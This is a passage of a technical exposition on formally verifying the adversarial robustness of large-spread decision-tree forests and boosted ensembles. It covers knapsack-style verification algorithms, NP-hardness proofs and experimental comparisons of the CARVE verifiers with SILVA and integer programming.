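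The large-spread forests were at least as robust as the ordinary forests in all 24 cases, and sometimes much more robust. This was a side benefit, since the large-spread condition was meant to speed up verification. When thresholds are far apart, one small change to the input can no longer flip many trees at once. The large-spread forests also relied on different features. On REWEMA, the ordinary forests relied on a few numerical features, while the large-spread forests gave more weight to categorical and ordinal features, whose values are so far apart that a small change cannot cross a threshold between them. On Webspam, the ordinary forests also used features whose values cluster near zero, while the large-spread forests relied more on features with scattered values.

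Part of the advantage may come from how Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings of LSE. They used the average of accuracy and robustness on validation data, which favours robust forests whatever effect the large-spread condition itself has.

They also verified the same large-spread forests under $L_1$ and $L_2$, where SILVA is not exact. At equal budgets, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attackers are weaker than the $L_\infty$ attacker. For the small digit forest with $k = 0.015$, robustness was 83% under $L_\infty$, 88% under $L_2$ and 93% under $L_1$. On REWEMA and Webspam, the norm made almost no difference to robustness.

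For the timings, they took the large digit forests with $k = 0.015$ and a test set of about 4,200 images. SILVA left 434 images undecided after one second each and 190 after a minute. After three minutes 166 remained, and it had still not settled any of these after ten. With limits of one minute and 64 GB of memory per image, the totals were:

| Verifier and forest | Total time | Peak memory | Undecided |
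|---|---|---|---|
| SILVA, ordinary forest | 14,448 s | 64 GB | 190 |
| CARVE, large-spread forest | 129 s | 0.03 GB | 0 |

CARVE was 112 times faster, but the two tools checked different forests, so the speedup reflects both the algorithm and the model. Under $L_\infty$ the model's effect could be large. In a large-spread forest the attacker can reach the worst leaf of every tree at once, which makes the simple tree-by-tree bound exact. SILVA should then be able to verify every robust input with its first interval, without splitting any boxes. CARVE's advantage is under the other norms, where the changes that affect different trees draw on a shared perturbation budget and SILVA can only approximate.

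Training large-spread forests takes extra time, which offsets some of the time saved in verification. With 75 trees or fewer, LSE finished within 150 seconds on every dataset. With 101 trees of depth 6 and the largest budget, it took 13 seconds on REWEMA, 113 on Fashion-MNIST, 137 on MNIST and 1,835 on Webspam. Limiting the Webspam trees to depth 5 cut the time to 122 seconds. The steep rise is consistent with how the algorithm works, since one more level can double the number of thresholds and each new threshold must be far enough from those in all the other trees.

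The budget is also fixed at training time. A forest trained for $k = 0.015$ is large-spread for every smaller budget, so CARVE can verify it against weaker attackers. For a larger budget, the thresholds may be too close together, in which case the owner would have to train a new forest.

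## Verifying large-spread boosted ensembles

For a large-spread voting forest, a verifier can sort the trees by the size of the change needed to flip each one, then flip as many as the attacker's budget allows, starting with the smallest change. The same strategy can produce false proofs when the trees add up leaf scores. The three stumps from the first section, which are large-spread for every budget, are an example. The input $(0,0,0)$ has true class $+1$ and a summed score of 2.0, the decision threshold is 0, and the attacker has an $L_1$ budget of 2.6.

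| Tree | Change needed | Fall in the summed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

A verifier that first attacks the tree requiring the smallest perturbation stops at a sum of 1.4 and reports the input as robust, even though attacking tree 3 would succeed.

Starting with the largest fall, or with the largest fall per unit of budget, would find the attack on tree 3, but these orderings can fail too. Suppose tree 3's bad leaf is $-0.1$ instead of $-1.5$, the decision threshold is 0.85 instead of 0, and the budget is 3.2. Tree 3 still has the largest fall (1.1) and the largest fall per unit of budget (0.42, compared with 0.38 for the other two trees). Both orderings therefore start with tree 3, which lowers the sum only to 0.9 and leaves 0.6 of the budget. Attacking trees 1 and 2 instead uses the whole budget and lowers the sum to 0.8, which is below the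 threshold.

In 2025, Calzavara and colleagues therefore gave up on ordering the trees and wrote the attacker's choice as an optimisation problem.

### Adversarial gain and the optimisation problem

The *adversarial gain* of a leaf is how far moving the input to that leaf shifts the summed score towards the wrong class. Suppose the input reaches a leaf with score $s_o$ in tree $i$, and another leaf $j$ of the same tree has score $s_{ij}$. If $y$ is the true class, written as $+1$ or $-1$, the gain of leaf $j$ is

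$$G_{ij} = y\,(s_o - s_{ij}).$$

A lower leaf score therefore counts as a gain when the true class is $+1$, and a higher one when it is $-1$.

The original leaf has a gain of 0, and a leaf that pushes the score towards the right class has a negative gain.

One tree can offer several attacks. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with the two-level tree from the first section and the input $(9.1,\ 0.1)$, whose true class is $-1$, so the attacker wants a higher score. The input lands in the leaf with a score of 0.2. If values change in steps of 0.1, the other three leaves compare as follows under $L_1$:

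| Leaf | Leaf score | Smallest change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 10$, $x_2 > 5$ | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| $x_1 > 10$, $x_2 \le 8$ | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| $x_1 > 10$, $x_2 > 8$ | 0.6 | 9.0 | 0.4 |

The leaf with a score of 0.6 is never worth choosing, because the leaf with 0.8 offers a larger gain for a smaller change. The choice between the leaves with 0.8 and 0.3 depends on what the attacker does to the other trees. The leaf with 0.8 gives six times the gain of the leaf with 0.3 for five times the change, but an attacker who has only 1.0 of the budget left after attacking other trees can reach only the leaf with 0.3.

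For each tree $i$ and each reachable leaf $j$, let $\delta_{ij}$ be the smallest change that moves the input into that leaf, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the attacker chooses the leaf and 0 otherwise. The best attack solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\, G_{ij}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \Big\| \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\, \delta_{ij} \Big\|_p \le k,\\
& \sum_{j} z_{ij} \le 1 \quad \text{for every tree } i, \qquad z_{ij} \in \{0,1\}.
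\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint keeps the combined change within the budget, and the second allows at most one leaf per tree. If every $z_{ij}$ of a tree is 0, the input stays in its original leaf. Without the second constraint, the attacker of the two-level tree could claim the gains of 0.6 and 0.1 together for a change of 6.0. But the input $(10.1,\ 5.1)$ lands in the leaf with a score of 0.3, so the gain is only 0.1.

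We write $\Gamma$ for the maximum. If the true class is $+1$, the lowest sum the attacker can reach is $\hat{T}(x) - \Gamma$, and a correctly classified input is robust exactly when this sum is at or above the threshold. If the true class is $-1$, the highest sum the attacker can reach is $\hat{T}(x) + \Gamma$, which must be strictly below the threshold because a tie goes to class $+1$.

The answer is exact because, in a large-spread ensemble, the attacker can use each feature against at most one tree. The attacker can therefore reach any combination of leaves that satisfies the constraints, and the gains of any real attack add up to its effect on the summed score.

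Calzavara and colleagues describe two versions of the verifier. One adds up the chosen changes and runs the ensemble on the altered input, which produces a concrete attack if one exists. The other only compares $\Gamma$ with the distance between the sum and the threshold. After solving the optimisation problem, the first version takes $O(dN)$ time, for $d$ features and $N$ nodes, and the second takes $O(N)$. Their tool, CARVE-GBM, uses the second.

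The integer program for arbitrary ensembles needs many more constraints because it has to exclude combinations of leaves that no single input can reach. The large-spread condition already excludes these combinations. The attacker still has to divide one budget among the trees, and how hard that is depends on the norm.

### Under $L_\infty$, one pass over the trees

When several changes have no feature in common, the $L_\infty$ size of their combination is the largest of their separate sizes. Every reachable leaf needs a change of at most $k$, so any choice of reachable leaves, one per tree, stays within the budget. The attacker simply takes the leaf with the highest gain in each tree:

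$$\Gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j G_{ij}.$$

A verifier can find these leaves in one traversal of the ensemble, so verification takes $O(N)$ time.

For an input of class $+1$, subtracting the highest gain from a tree's original leaf score leaves the lowest reachable leaf score of that tree. Hence

$$\hat{T}(x) - \Gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_j s_{ij},$$

with $j$ running over the reachable leaves. This is the tree-by-tree bound, the cheapest and crudest of the sound methods for ordinary ensembles. On a large-spread ensemble it is exact, so verification under $L_\infty$ needs no new algorithm at all, only a model that satisfies the condition.

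In the three-stump example with $k = 2$, this gives $\Gamma = 1.2$ and the lowest sum of 0.8 found in the first section. With $k = 2.6$, the attacker can reach the bad leaf in each of the three trees at once, and the lowest sum falls to $-1.7$.

### Under the other norms, a knapsack problem

Under $L_0$ and $L_p$ the attacks on different trees compete for one budget. Let the cost $c_{ij}$ be the number of features that $\delta_{ij}$ changes under $L_0$, or $\|\delta_{ij}\|_p^p$ under $L_p$. Let the capacity $C$ be $k$ under $L_0$ and $k^p$ under $L_p$. Since the changes have no feature in common, their costs add up, and the budget constraint becomes

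$$\sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\, c_{ij} \le C.$$

This is a variant of the *0-1 knapsack problem*, in which one packs a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable selection of items. The leaves are the items, their gains are the values, and their costs are the weights. The only difference is that the attacker may take at most one item from each tree.

If all the costs are whole numbers, dynamic programming solves the problem. Let $M[i,q]$ be the largest total gain that the attacker can get from the first $i$ trees at a total cost of at most $q$. Then $M[0,q] = 0$ and

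$$M[i,q] = \max\Big( M[i-1,\,q],\ \max_{j\,:\,c_{ij} \le q} \big( M[i-1,\,q-c_{ij}] + G_{ij} \big) \Big).$$

The first term covers the case where tree $i$ is not attacked. The second covers each leaf of tree $i$ reachable within the capacity, with the remaining capacity used optimally on the earlier trees. The answer is $\Gamma = M[m, C]$. On an arbitrary ensemble this could fail, because a change made to attack tree $i$ might undo an attack on an earlier tree.

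In the three-stump example under $L_1$, values change in steps of 0.1, so one can count the costs in tenths. They are 16, 16 and 26, with a capacity of 26. The full table has 27 columns, but the entries change only at 16 and 26:

| Trees considered | $q$ from 0 to 15 | $q$ from 16 to 25 | $q = 26$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

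Adding tree 2 changes nothing, because attacking trees 1 and 2 together would require 32, which exceeds the budget. The bottom right entry is the larger of 0.6, from leaving tree 3 alone, and $M[2,0] + 2.5 = 2.5$, from using the whole budget on it. Therefore $\Gamma = 2.5$, the lowest sum is $-0.5$, and the verifier correctly reports that the input is not robust.

The bottom row also gives the answer for every smaller budget. An attack needs a gain of more than 2.0, and the first entry above 2.0 is in column 26, which matches the smallest successful $L_1$ budget given in the first section. Under $L_0$ each of the three attacks uses 1 unit of the budget, and with a capacity of 1 the best choice is again tree 3. Under $L_2$ the attacks use the squared amounts 2.56, 2.56 and 6.76, which must be counted in hundredths to be whole numbers: 256, 256 and 676. A budget of 2.6 then gives a capacity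 of 676. Trees 1 and 2 would now fit together, at 512, but attacking both would gain only 1.2, so tree 3 is still the best target.

For each column, the verifier checks every leaf of the ensemble once, which takes $O(N \cdot C)$ time. Calzavara and colleagues give the bound as $O(m \cdot C \cdot 2^D)$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree. The two bounds agree when the trees are balanced, but $2^D$ greatly overstates the number of leaves in a long, lopsided tree. In general, the running time is *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning that it is polynomial in the value of $C$ but not in its number of digits, because each extra digit makes the table ten times as wide.

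### Scaling and safe rounding

Costs measured on real-valued features are rarely whole numbers, so Calzavara and colleagues multiply the costs and the capacity by a power of ten large enough to remove the decimals. The width of the table then depends heavily on the norm. If distances have three decimals, a budget of 0.15 gives a capacity of 150 under $L_1$. Under $L_2$, the squared distances have six decimals and the capacity is 22,500. Under $L_3$, it is 3,375,000. The common practice of rounding features to a coarse grid before training keeps the number of decimals small.

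If the features have too many decimals, the verifier can drop some of the decimals, provided that it rounds in the attacker's favour by rounding the size of each perturbation down and the capacity up. It then misses no real attacks, but it may also accept combinations of perturbations that slightly exceed the true capacity.

Rounding can cause a false alarm in the modified example, where tree 3's bad leaf is $-0.1$ and the threshold is 0.85. The smallest successful attack has an $L_1$ size of 3.2, so the input is robust for a budget of 3.0. In whole units, however, the perturbations needed for the three trees round to 1, 1 and 2, and the capacity is 3. Attacking trees 1 and 3 together then appears to fit within the capacity. This would lower the sum by 1.7, more than the 1.15 needed to reach the threshold, so the verifier raises an alarm. In tenths, the smallest successful attack has size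 32 and the capacity is 30, so the verifier correctly finds the input robust.

A standard argument about knapsack problems, which is not in the paper, bounds the error from rounding. Rounding a cost down removes less than one unit, and rounding the capacity up adds less than one. If the verifier raises an alarm over an attack on $q$ trees, the true cost of that attack is therefore less than $C$ plus $q+1$ units. The unit doesn't have to be a power of ten. With a unit of $\varepsilon C/(m+1)$, the table has about $(m+1)/\varepsilon$ columns however many decimals the costs have, and a false alarm is possible only if some attack costs less than $(1+\varepsilon)C$. For 100 trees and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 10,100 columns. A sound verifier can run in polynomial time and err only on inputs whose smallest successful attack is just over the budget.

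Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, had already tried a rounded dynamic program of this kind on ensembles of stumps, going through the features instead of the trees. A stump depends on a single feature, so all the stumps that test the same feature add up to one step function of that feature, and each feature contributes separately to the sum. The method therefore works however close together the thresholds are.

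They compared the program with exact integer programming under $L_1$ on five datasets, using ensembles of 20 stumps. The share of test inputs without a proof of robustness differed by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the rounded program was 40 to 120 times faster. These were very small models, but rounding evidently had little effect on how many inputs could be proved robust.

### Spacing the thresholds cannot remove the hardness

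Calzavara and colleagues prove that exact verification of large-spread boosted ensembles is NP-hard under $L_1$. They use a short reduction from *subset sum*, a standard hard problem that asks whether some of the given positive whole numbers $s_1, \dots, s_m$ add up to exactly a target $B$.

1. For each number $s_i$, create one feature and one stump. The stump tests $x_i \le s_i$ and returns 0 if this is true and $s_i$ otherwise.
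2. Set every feature of the input to $\zeta = 1/(m+1)$. All the tests are then true and the summed score is 0.
3. Let the decision threshold and the $L_1$ budget both be $B$, and let the true class be $-1$.

Crossing the threshold of stump $i$ uses just over $s_i - \zeta$ of the attacker's budget and raises the sum by $s_i$. An attack succeeds if the $s_i$ of the crossed thresholds add up to at least $B$. The budget limits their total to $B$ plus $\zeta$ for each crossed threshold, which is less than $B + 1$. Since the $s_i$ are whole numbers, those in a successful attack must add up to exactly $B$. Conversely, any selection that adds up to $B$ gives a successful attack, because the offset $\zeta$ leaves room for the small step past each threshold. The input is therefore robust exactly when the subset-sum problem has no solution.

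For example, the numbers 3, 4 and 6 give $\zeta = 0.25$. If the target is 9, crossing the thresholds for 3 and 6 takes a total perturbation of just over $2.75 + 5.75 = 8.5$ and raises the sum to 9, so the attack succeeds. If the target is 8, no selection adds up to it. The smallest perturbation that raises the sum to at least 8 still crosses the thresholds for 3 and 6, which exceeds the budget of 8, so the input is robust.

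The construction needs only stumps, each testing a different feature, so the ensemble is large-spread for every budget. No stricter rule about the distance between thresholds would exclude it, nor would limiting the depth of the trees or forbidding them to share features. The difficulty comes from dividing one budget among attacks with unequal gains, whereas in the 3-SAT proof for arbitrary ensembles it comes from variables that many trees test. If the same stumps cast equal votes, the 2023 sorting algorithm of Calzavara and colleagues would verify them in $O(N + m \log m)$ time.

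The proof extends to weighted voting. Subtracting $s_i/2$ from both leaf scores of each stump $i$ and lowering the decision threshold by the sum of these amounts leaves every decision unchanged. Each stump then returns $+s_i/2$ or $-s_i/2$, which is a vote with weight $s_i/2$. A constant tree can bring the threshold back to 0. Exact verification is therefore NP-hard when trees may have different weights, even if both leaf scores in each tree have the same magnitude.

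For $p > 1$, the paper's appendix raises the thresholds, the leaf scores, the budget and the decision threshold to the power $p$. This version of the reduction gives wrong answers. For example, with the numbers 3 and 4, the target 5 and $p = 2$, the two stumps have thresholds of 9 and 16 and leaf scores of the same size, and the budget is 25. Crossing both thresholds takes a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of about 18 and raises the sum to 25, so the attack succeeds even though no subset of 3 and 4 adds up to 5.

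The theorem is correct for these norms, and taking roots instead of powers repairs the proof. The input is at 0, and stump $i$ has its threshold at $s_i^{1/p}$ and keeps its leaf score of $s_i$. Changing the output of stump $i$ then requires a perturbation whose $p$-th power is just over $s_i$. With a decision threshold of $B$ and a budget of $(B + \tfrac{1}{2})^{1/p}$, the argument works as it does under $L_1$, and the extra $\tfrac{1}{2}$ allows the roots to be rounded to a finite number of digits.

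Wang and colleagues used such roots in 2020 to prove that exact verification of summed stumps is NP-complete for every $p$ strictly between 0 and infinity. They start from the knapsack problem and turn each item of weight $w_i$ and value $v_i$ into a stump whose threshold is $w_i^{1/p}$ away from the input and whose score falls by $v_i$ on the other side. This construction, too, has one stump per feature, so it is large-spread. Their proof therefore implied that verifying large-spread boosted ensembles is hard for these norms, three years before the class was defined.

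### The claim of hardness under $L_0$

The theorem in the 2025 paper also covers $p = 0$, where it conflicts with the paper's own algorithm. Under $L_0$, a cost is a number of features, so it is a whole number no greater than $d$. Calzavara and colleagues call their algorithm pseudo-polynomial here too, because the budget $k$ is unbounded in their view. But an attacker can change at most $d$ features, so a verifier can replace any larger budget with $d$. The table then has at most $d+1$ columns, and the recurrence takes $O(N \cdot d)$ time. This is polynomial in the size of the problem, since the verifier has to read $N$ nodes and an input with $d$ features.

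If the theorem were right for $p = 0$, every problem in NP would have a polynomial algorithm. The error is in the reduction. For each number $s_i$, the appendix creates $s_i$ new features and a tree that tests them in a chain. The tree returns $s_i$ if the attacker changes all $s_i$ features, and 0 otherwise. The attack then changes $s_i$ features and gains $s_i$, as the argument requires, but the number of splits in the tree equals the *value* of $s_i$.

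Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large, because dynamic programming solves it quickly otherwise. A list of fifty 15-digit numbers has 750 digits, while the corresponding trees would have at least $5 \times 10^{15}$ splits. Building them takes exponential time, so the reduction doesn't prove NP-hardness.

Even if we write out only the one leaf per tree that offers a gain, as the appendix argues we can, the path to that leaf still has $s_i$ splits, and the input still needs a value for each of the $s_i$ features. A compressed notation could shorten such chains, but the question would then be about compressed descriptions of models, whereas the verification algorithms work on trees with explicit nodes.

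Exact verification of large-spread boosted ensembles under $L_0$ is therefore possible in polynomial time, and the hardness result holds only for $p \ge 1$. Similarly, Wang and colleagues verify summed stumps exactly under $L_0$ in $O(m + d \log d)$ time. For each feature, they find the largest fall in the sum that any value of that feature can cause, then sort the features by this fall and add up the $k$ largest.

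In their experiments where the attacker could change one feature, this method found no robust inputs on a diabetes dataset. On images of the digits 1 and 5, it found 4.5% of test inputs non-robust. The method is exact, so none of these are false alarms, although under $L_0$ the attacker may set the feature to any value, however implausible.

The table summarizes the complexity results. Under $L_\infty$, the exact method for stumps comes from *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which also treats each feature separately.

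| Ensemble | $L_\infty$ | $L_0$ | $L_p$, $1 \le p < \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard majority voting, large-spread | $O(N)$ | $O(N + m \log m)$ | $O(N + m \log m)$ |
| Summed scores, stumps with any thresholds | polynomial | $O(m + d \log d)$ | NP-complete |
| Summed scores, large-spread | $O(N)$ | $O(N \cdot d)$ | NP-hard, but pseudo-polynomial |
| Summed scores, any trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

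For summed scores, the large-spread condition allows verification in polynomial time under $L_\infty$ and $L_0$. Under $L_1$ and $L_2$, it makes the problem easier, but still not solvable in polynomial time.

### Leaf scores with few distinct values

Verification is easy with equal votes and hard with arbitrary leaf scores. To examine the cases in between, the following derivation applies standard knapsack methods to the large-spread problem. It does not appear in either paper.

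If every leaf score in the ensemble is one of $r$ values, the summed score depends only on how many trees return each value. With $m$ trees there are at most $(m+1)^{r-1}$ possible lists of counts, because the last count follows from the others.

Instead of the largest gain for each cost, the verifier can store the lowest cost for each list of counts. Let $K[i, n]$ be the lowest total cost at which the first $i$ trees return the values in the numbers given by the list $n$. Then

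$$K[i, n] = \min_{j} \big( K[i-1,\ n - e_{ij}] + c_{ij} \big),$$

where $j$ runs over the reachable leaves of tree $i$, including the original leaf at a cost of 0, and $e_{ij}$ is a list with a 1 for the value in leaf $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The recurrence starts with a cost of 0 for no trees, and impossible lists have infinite cost. After the last tree, the verifier checks whether any list whose total is on the wrong side of the threshold has a cost of at most $C$.

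This takes $O(N \cdot (m+1)^{r-1})$ time, which is polynomial for any fixed $r$. The costs can have any number of decimals, so they need no scaling. With $r = 2$, the problem is the same as counting votes against a fixed quota, and sorting is faster. With $r = 3$ and 100 trees, there are about 10,000 lists. With $r = 10$, there are up to about $10^{18}$, so this method is practical only when the number of values is very small.

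The verifier can handle many more distinct leaf scores if they are evenly spaced. If all leaf scores are multiples of some step and span $L$ steps from lowest to highest, the sum of $m$ trees can take at most $mL + 1$ values. The verifier can store the lowest cost for each possible sum, which takes $O(N \cdot m \cdot L)$ time. An ensemble of 500 trees with 256 evenly spaced leaf scores has at most 127,501 different sums. A large-spread ensemble is therefore easy to verify if either its costs or its leaf scores are small multiples of a common unit. The subset-sum proof uses large numbers for both.

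Ordinary gradient boosting produces leaf scores that are nearly all different. A developer could round them to a grid after training and then verify and deploy the rounded model, losing some accuracy. Alternatively, the verifier can leave the model unchanged and round only the gains, always upwards to the next multiple of a step $u$. It remains sound because it never underestimates the attacker's total gain, and it overestimates that gain by less than $m \cdot u$. With 500 trees and a step of 0.0001, it can raise a false alarm only if the attacker can bring the sum to within 0.05 of the threshold.

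## Training large-spread boosted ensembles, and the measured results

Ordinary boosting does not produce large-spread models, because it reuses the same useful thresholds in tree after tree. In 2025, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, an open-source boosting library comparable to XGBoost, to train models that their verifier can handle.

### Forbidding thresholds that are too close

The modified library records the thresholds used to split each feature. Once a tree has split feature $f$ at $v$, no later tree may split $f$ within $2k$ of $v$.

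Suppose a feature takes values from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.1, and the budget is $k = 2$. If the first tree splits at 10, later trees cannot use any threshold from 6 to 14. If the next two trees split as near the middle as they can, at 14.1 and 5.9, and two more split at 18.2 and 1.8, every remaining value lies within 4 of a used threshold, so a sixth tree cannot split the feature. If the first three trees split at 4, 12 and 19 instead, even a fourth tree cannot split it. Each tree picks the split that helps it most, without regard to which thresholds remain for later trees.

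A large tree can also use up many thresholds at once. Training stops when no remaining permitted split improves the model, even if the ensemble has fewer trees than the user asked for.

The rule also changes the effect of the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, each tree applies only a tenth of the correction it computes. In ordinary boosting, later trees make much of the remaining correction by splitting in nearly the same places. Under the rule, they have to use other thresholds or features.

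Calzavara and colleagues' 2023 training algorithm for voting forests moved thresholds after training and left the votes unchanged. Under the LightGBM rule, the library excludes thresholds before it selects a split, so it computes every leaf score for the splits the model uses. Later trees can then correct some of the errors caused by a second-best split.

The rule is much more restrictive under $L_0$. Because the attacker can change a value by any amount, once one tree uses a feature, no later tree can. An ensemble therefore cannot have more trees than features, and large trees exhaust the features quickly. A tree with 256 leaves has 255 splits, enough to use all 254 features of the Webspam dataset. Because the trees share no features, the ensemble's score is a sum of functions of separate groups of features, and the model can represent an interaction between two features only if the same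 tree tests both.

This restriction is the same for every $L_0$ budget, so one model works for all of them. Because no two trees share a feature, that model is also large-spread under every other norm, whatever the budget. The paper does not mention these advantages.

### The design of the 2025 experiments

Calzavara and colleagues used the two-class versions of Fashion-MNIST and MNIST from the 2023 experiments, together with Webspam. They left out REWEMA, the malware dataset on which the large voting forests had lost nine or ten points of accuracy. They trained on 55% of each dataset, tuned on 15% and tested on the remaining 30%. They cut the Webspam test set to about 4,160 inputs, the size of the Fashion-MNIST test set.

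The large-spread models trained for each norm and budget had up to 500 trees, 16 to 256 leaves per tree and a learning rate of 0.1, with early stopping set at 50 rounds. Ordinary GBDTs went through the same tuning. In both cases, the model with the highest validation accuracy was kept. Robustness was not a selection criterion, because computing it for the ordinary models would often have taken too long.

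Their tool CARVE-GBM verified the large-spread models. They verified the ordinary models with SILVA, the interval-based verifier, under $L_\infty$, and with the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues under $L_0$ and $L_1$. Both had ten seconds per input. The table gives the results at the largest budget for each norm, as ranges where inputs timed out.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
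|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | $L_0$, 3 | 97% | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | $L_1$, 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| MNIST | $L_0$, 3 | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% |
| MNIST | $L_1$, 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 80–88% | 84% |
| Webspam | $L_\infty$, 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |
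| Webspam | $L_0$, 3 | 99% | 96% | unknown | 79% |
| Webspam | $L_1$, 0.004 | 99% | 96% | unknown | 89% |

### Accuracy and robustness

Under $L_\infty$, the large-spread models matched the ordinary ones to the nearest percentage point on all three datasets at all three budgets. Under $L_0$ and $L_1$, they lost nothing on MNIST, at most one point on Fashion-MNIST, and two or three points on Webspam. Calzavara and colleagues call the loss on Webspam acceptable, but it may not be for a spam filter, since a drop from 99% to 96% means about four times as many mistakes.

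The robustness figures are harder to compare because timeouts leave wide ranges for the ordinary model. Under $L_\infty$, the large-spread model was certainly more robust in four of the nine settings: all three MNIST budgets and the smallest Fashion-MNIST budget. In the other five, its robustness falls inside the ordinary model's range, usually near the top, so the ordinary model could be slightly better or much worse. The large-spread model's robustness is known exactly. For the Webspam models in the table, 96% of test inputs are robust under the large-spread model, while the share for the ordinary model is known only to be between 61% and 97%.

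The clearest gain is on MNIST under $L_0$. When the attacker can change three pixels, the large-spread model is robust on 96% of the images and the ordinary one on at most 65%. The $L_0$ rule plausibly explains this. If every pixel belongs to one tree, changing three pixels can affect at most three trees, while in an ordinary ensemble an important pixel may appear in dozens.

On Fashion-MNIST, the large-spread model was less robust than the ordinary one at the largest $L_1$ budget, 0.15 (66% against 72%). Both figures are exact, so timeouts cannot explain the difference. Calzavara and colleagues found that such cases occur when the best large-spread model is noticeably smaller than the best ordinary one. The budget may explain the smaller size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.15 requires different trees' thresholds on the same pixel to be more than 0.3 apart, so at most four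 trees can use that pixel. At the smallest budget, 0.05, up to ten trees can, and the large-spread model was more robust (89% against 87%).

They suggest measuring robustness during tuning and choosing the model that best balances it with accuracy. This is practical for large-spread models because CARVE-GBM is fast enough to check every candidate.

On Webspam under $L_0$, the integer program timed out too often to give a figure for comparison. A classifier that always predicted the more common class would be robust on about 70% of the examples, so the 79% at a budget of three features is about nine points above that baseline.

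### Verification times

For the timings, Calzavara and colleagues trained another set of ordinary GBDTs, each with the same number of trees and nodes as its paired large-spread model. They verified 500 test inputs on both models in each pair. The table gives total times in seconds for some of the settings.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Existing verifier, ordinary model | CARVE-GBM, large-spread model |
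|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.005 | 172 | 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.015 | 3,448 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | $L_0$, 1 to 3 | 23 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | $L_1$, 0.15 | 39 | 4 |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.01 | 1 | 13 |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.02 | 4 | 4 |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| MNIST | $L_0$, 1 to 3 | 23 | 1 |
| MNIST | $L_1$, 0.05 | 157 | 8 |
| Webspam | $L_\infty$, 0.0008 | 2,142 | 4 |
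| Webspam | $L_0$, 1 to 3 | 902 | 2 |
| Webspam | $L_1$, 0.004 | 424 | 5 |

CARVE-GBM took at most 13 seconds, while SILVA took between 1 second and almost an hour. On MNIST, SILVA was 13 times faster than CARVE-GBM at the smallest budget and equally fast at the other two. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, except that an NP-hard problem can have easy instances. They stress that SILVA has no useful bound on its running time, so nobody can predict whether a new model will behave like the MNIST one or the Fashion-MNIST one.

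In a further test on Fashion-MNIST, the number of leaves stayed at 32 while the number of trees increased. The speed-up rose from about 10 times to more than 400 times for ensembles of 125 trees. The real gap may be larger, because the existing tools' times were capped at 30 seconds per input.

Under $L_\infty$, the gain should come almost entirely from the model rather than the verifier, for the same reason as with the voting forests. Timing SILVA on the large-spread models would have settled this, but Calzavara and colleagues did not do so.

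Model size also affects verification time. On the best ordinary MNIST model, the integer program left 42% of the inputs undecided under $L_0$ after ten seconds each, so it averaged at least 4.2 seconds per input. On the ordinary model of the same size as the large-spread one, it took 23 seconds for 500 inputs, or less than 0.05 seconds each. Using a smaller ordinary model therefore made the integer program roughly 90 times faster. Replacing that smaller model and the integer program with a large-spread model and CARVE-GBM gave a further speedup of about 23 times.

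Someone who wants quick proofs under $L_0$ on a task like this could thus consider using the integer program on a small ordinary GBDT. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy, which the paper does not report. The same approach would work less well on Webspam. The size-matched model still needed 1.8 seconds per input there, so verifying the original test set of about 100,000 inputs, which Calzavara and colleagues reduced, would take around two days.

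### Compared with large-spread voting forests

Calzavara and colleagues also compared their boosted models with the voting forests of 2023, under $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$. The forests had 101 trees of depth at most 6 and used the settings that had worked best in 2023. The boosted ensembles were of the same size, with 64 leaves per tree, as many as a full tree of depth 6 has. These are the results at the largest $L_\infty$ budget:

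| Dataset and budget | Accuracy, voting | Accuracy, summed | Robustness, voting | Robustness, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.015 | 92% | 97% | 89% | 88% |
| MNIST, 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Webspam, 0.0006 | 85% | 97% | 82% | 96% |

The boosted models were at least as accurate as the voting forests in all 27 combinations of dataset, norm and budget, and more robust in 26. The exception is the first row of the table, on Fashion-MNIST. The voting forest classifies 92% of those images correctly, and an attacker can lower that by 3 points. The boosted model classifies 97% correctly, but an attacker can lower that by 9 points. Its extra accuracy comes from images that a small change can cause it to misclassify.

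On Webspam the gap in accuracy is 12 points. Part of it has nothing to do with the large-spread condition, because an ordinary voting forest reached 94% there in 2023 and the ordinary GBDT reached 99%. The condition then cost the voting forest another 9 points and the boosted model only 2. (The division is rough, since the ordinary GBDT did not have to have 101 trees.)

Calzavara and colleagues attribute the advantage to boosting. That is probably the main reason, but the training methods also differ in that one spaces the thresholds after training and the other during it. The paper does not include a voting forest trained with the LightGBM-style rule, which would separate the two effects.

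### Limits on the score instead of the class

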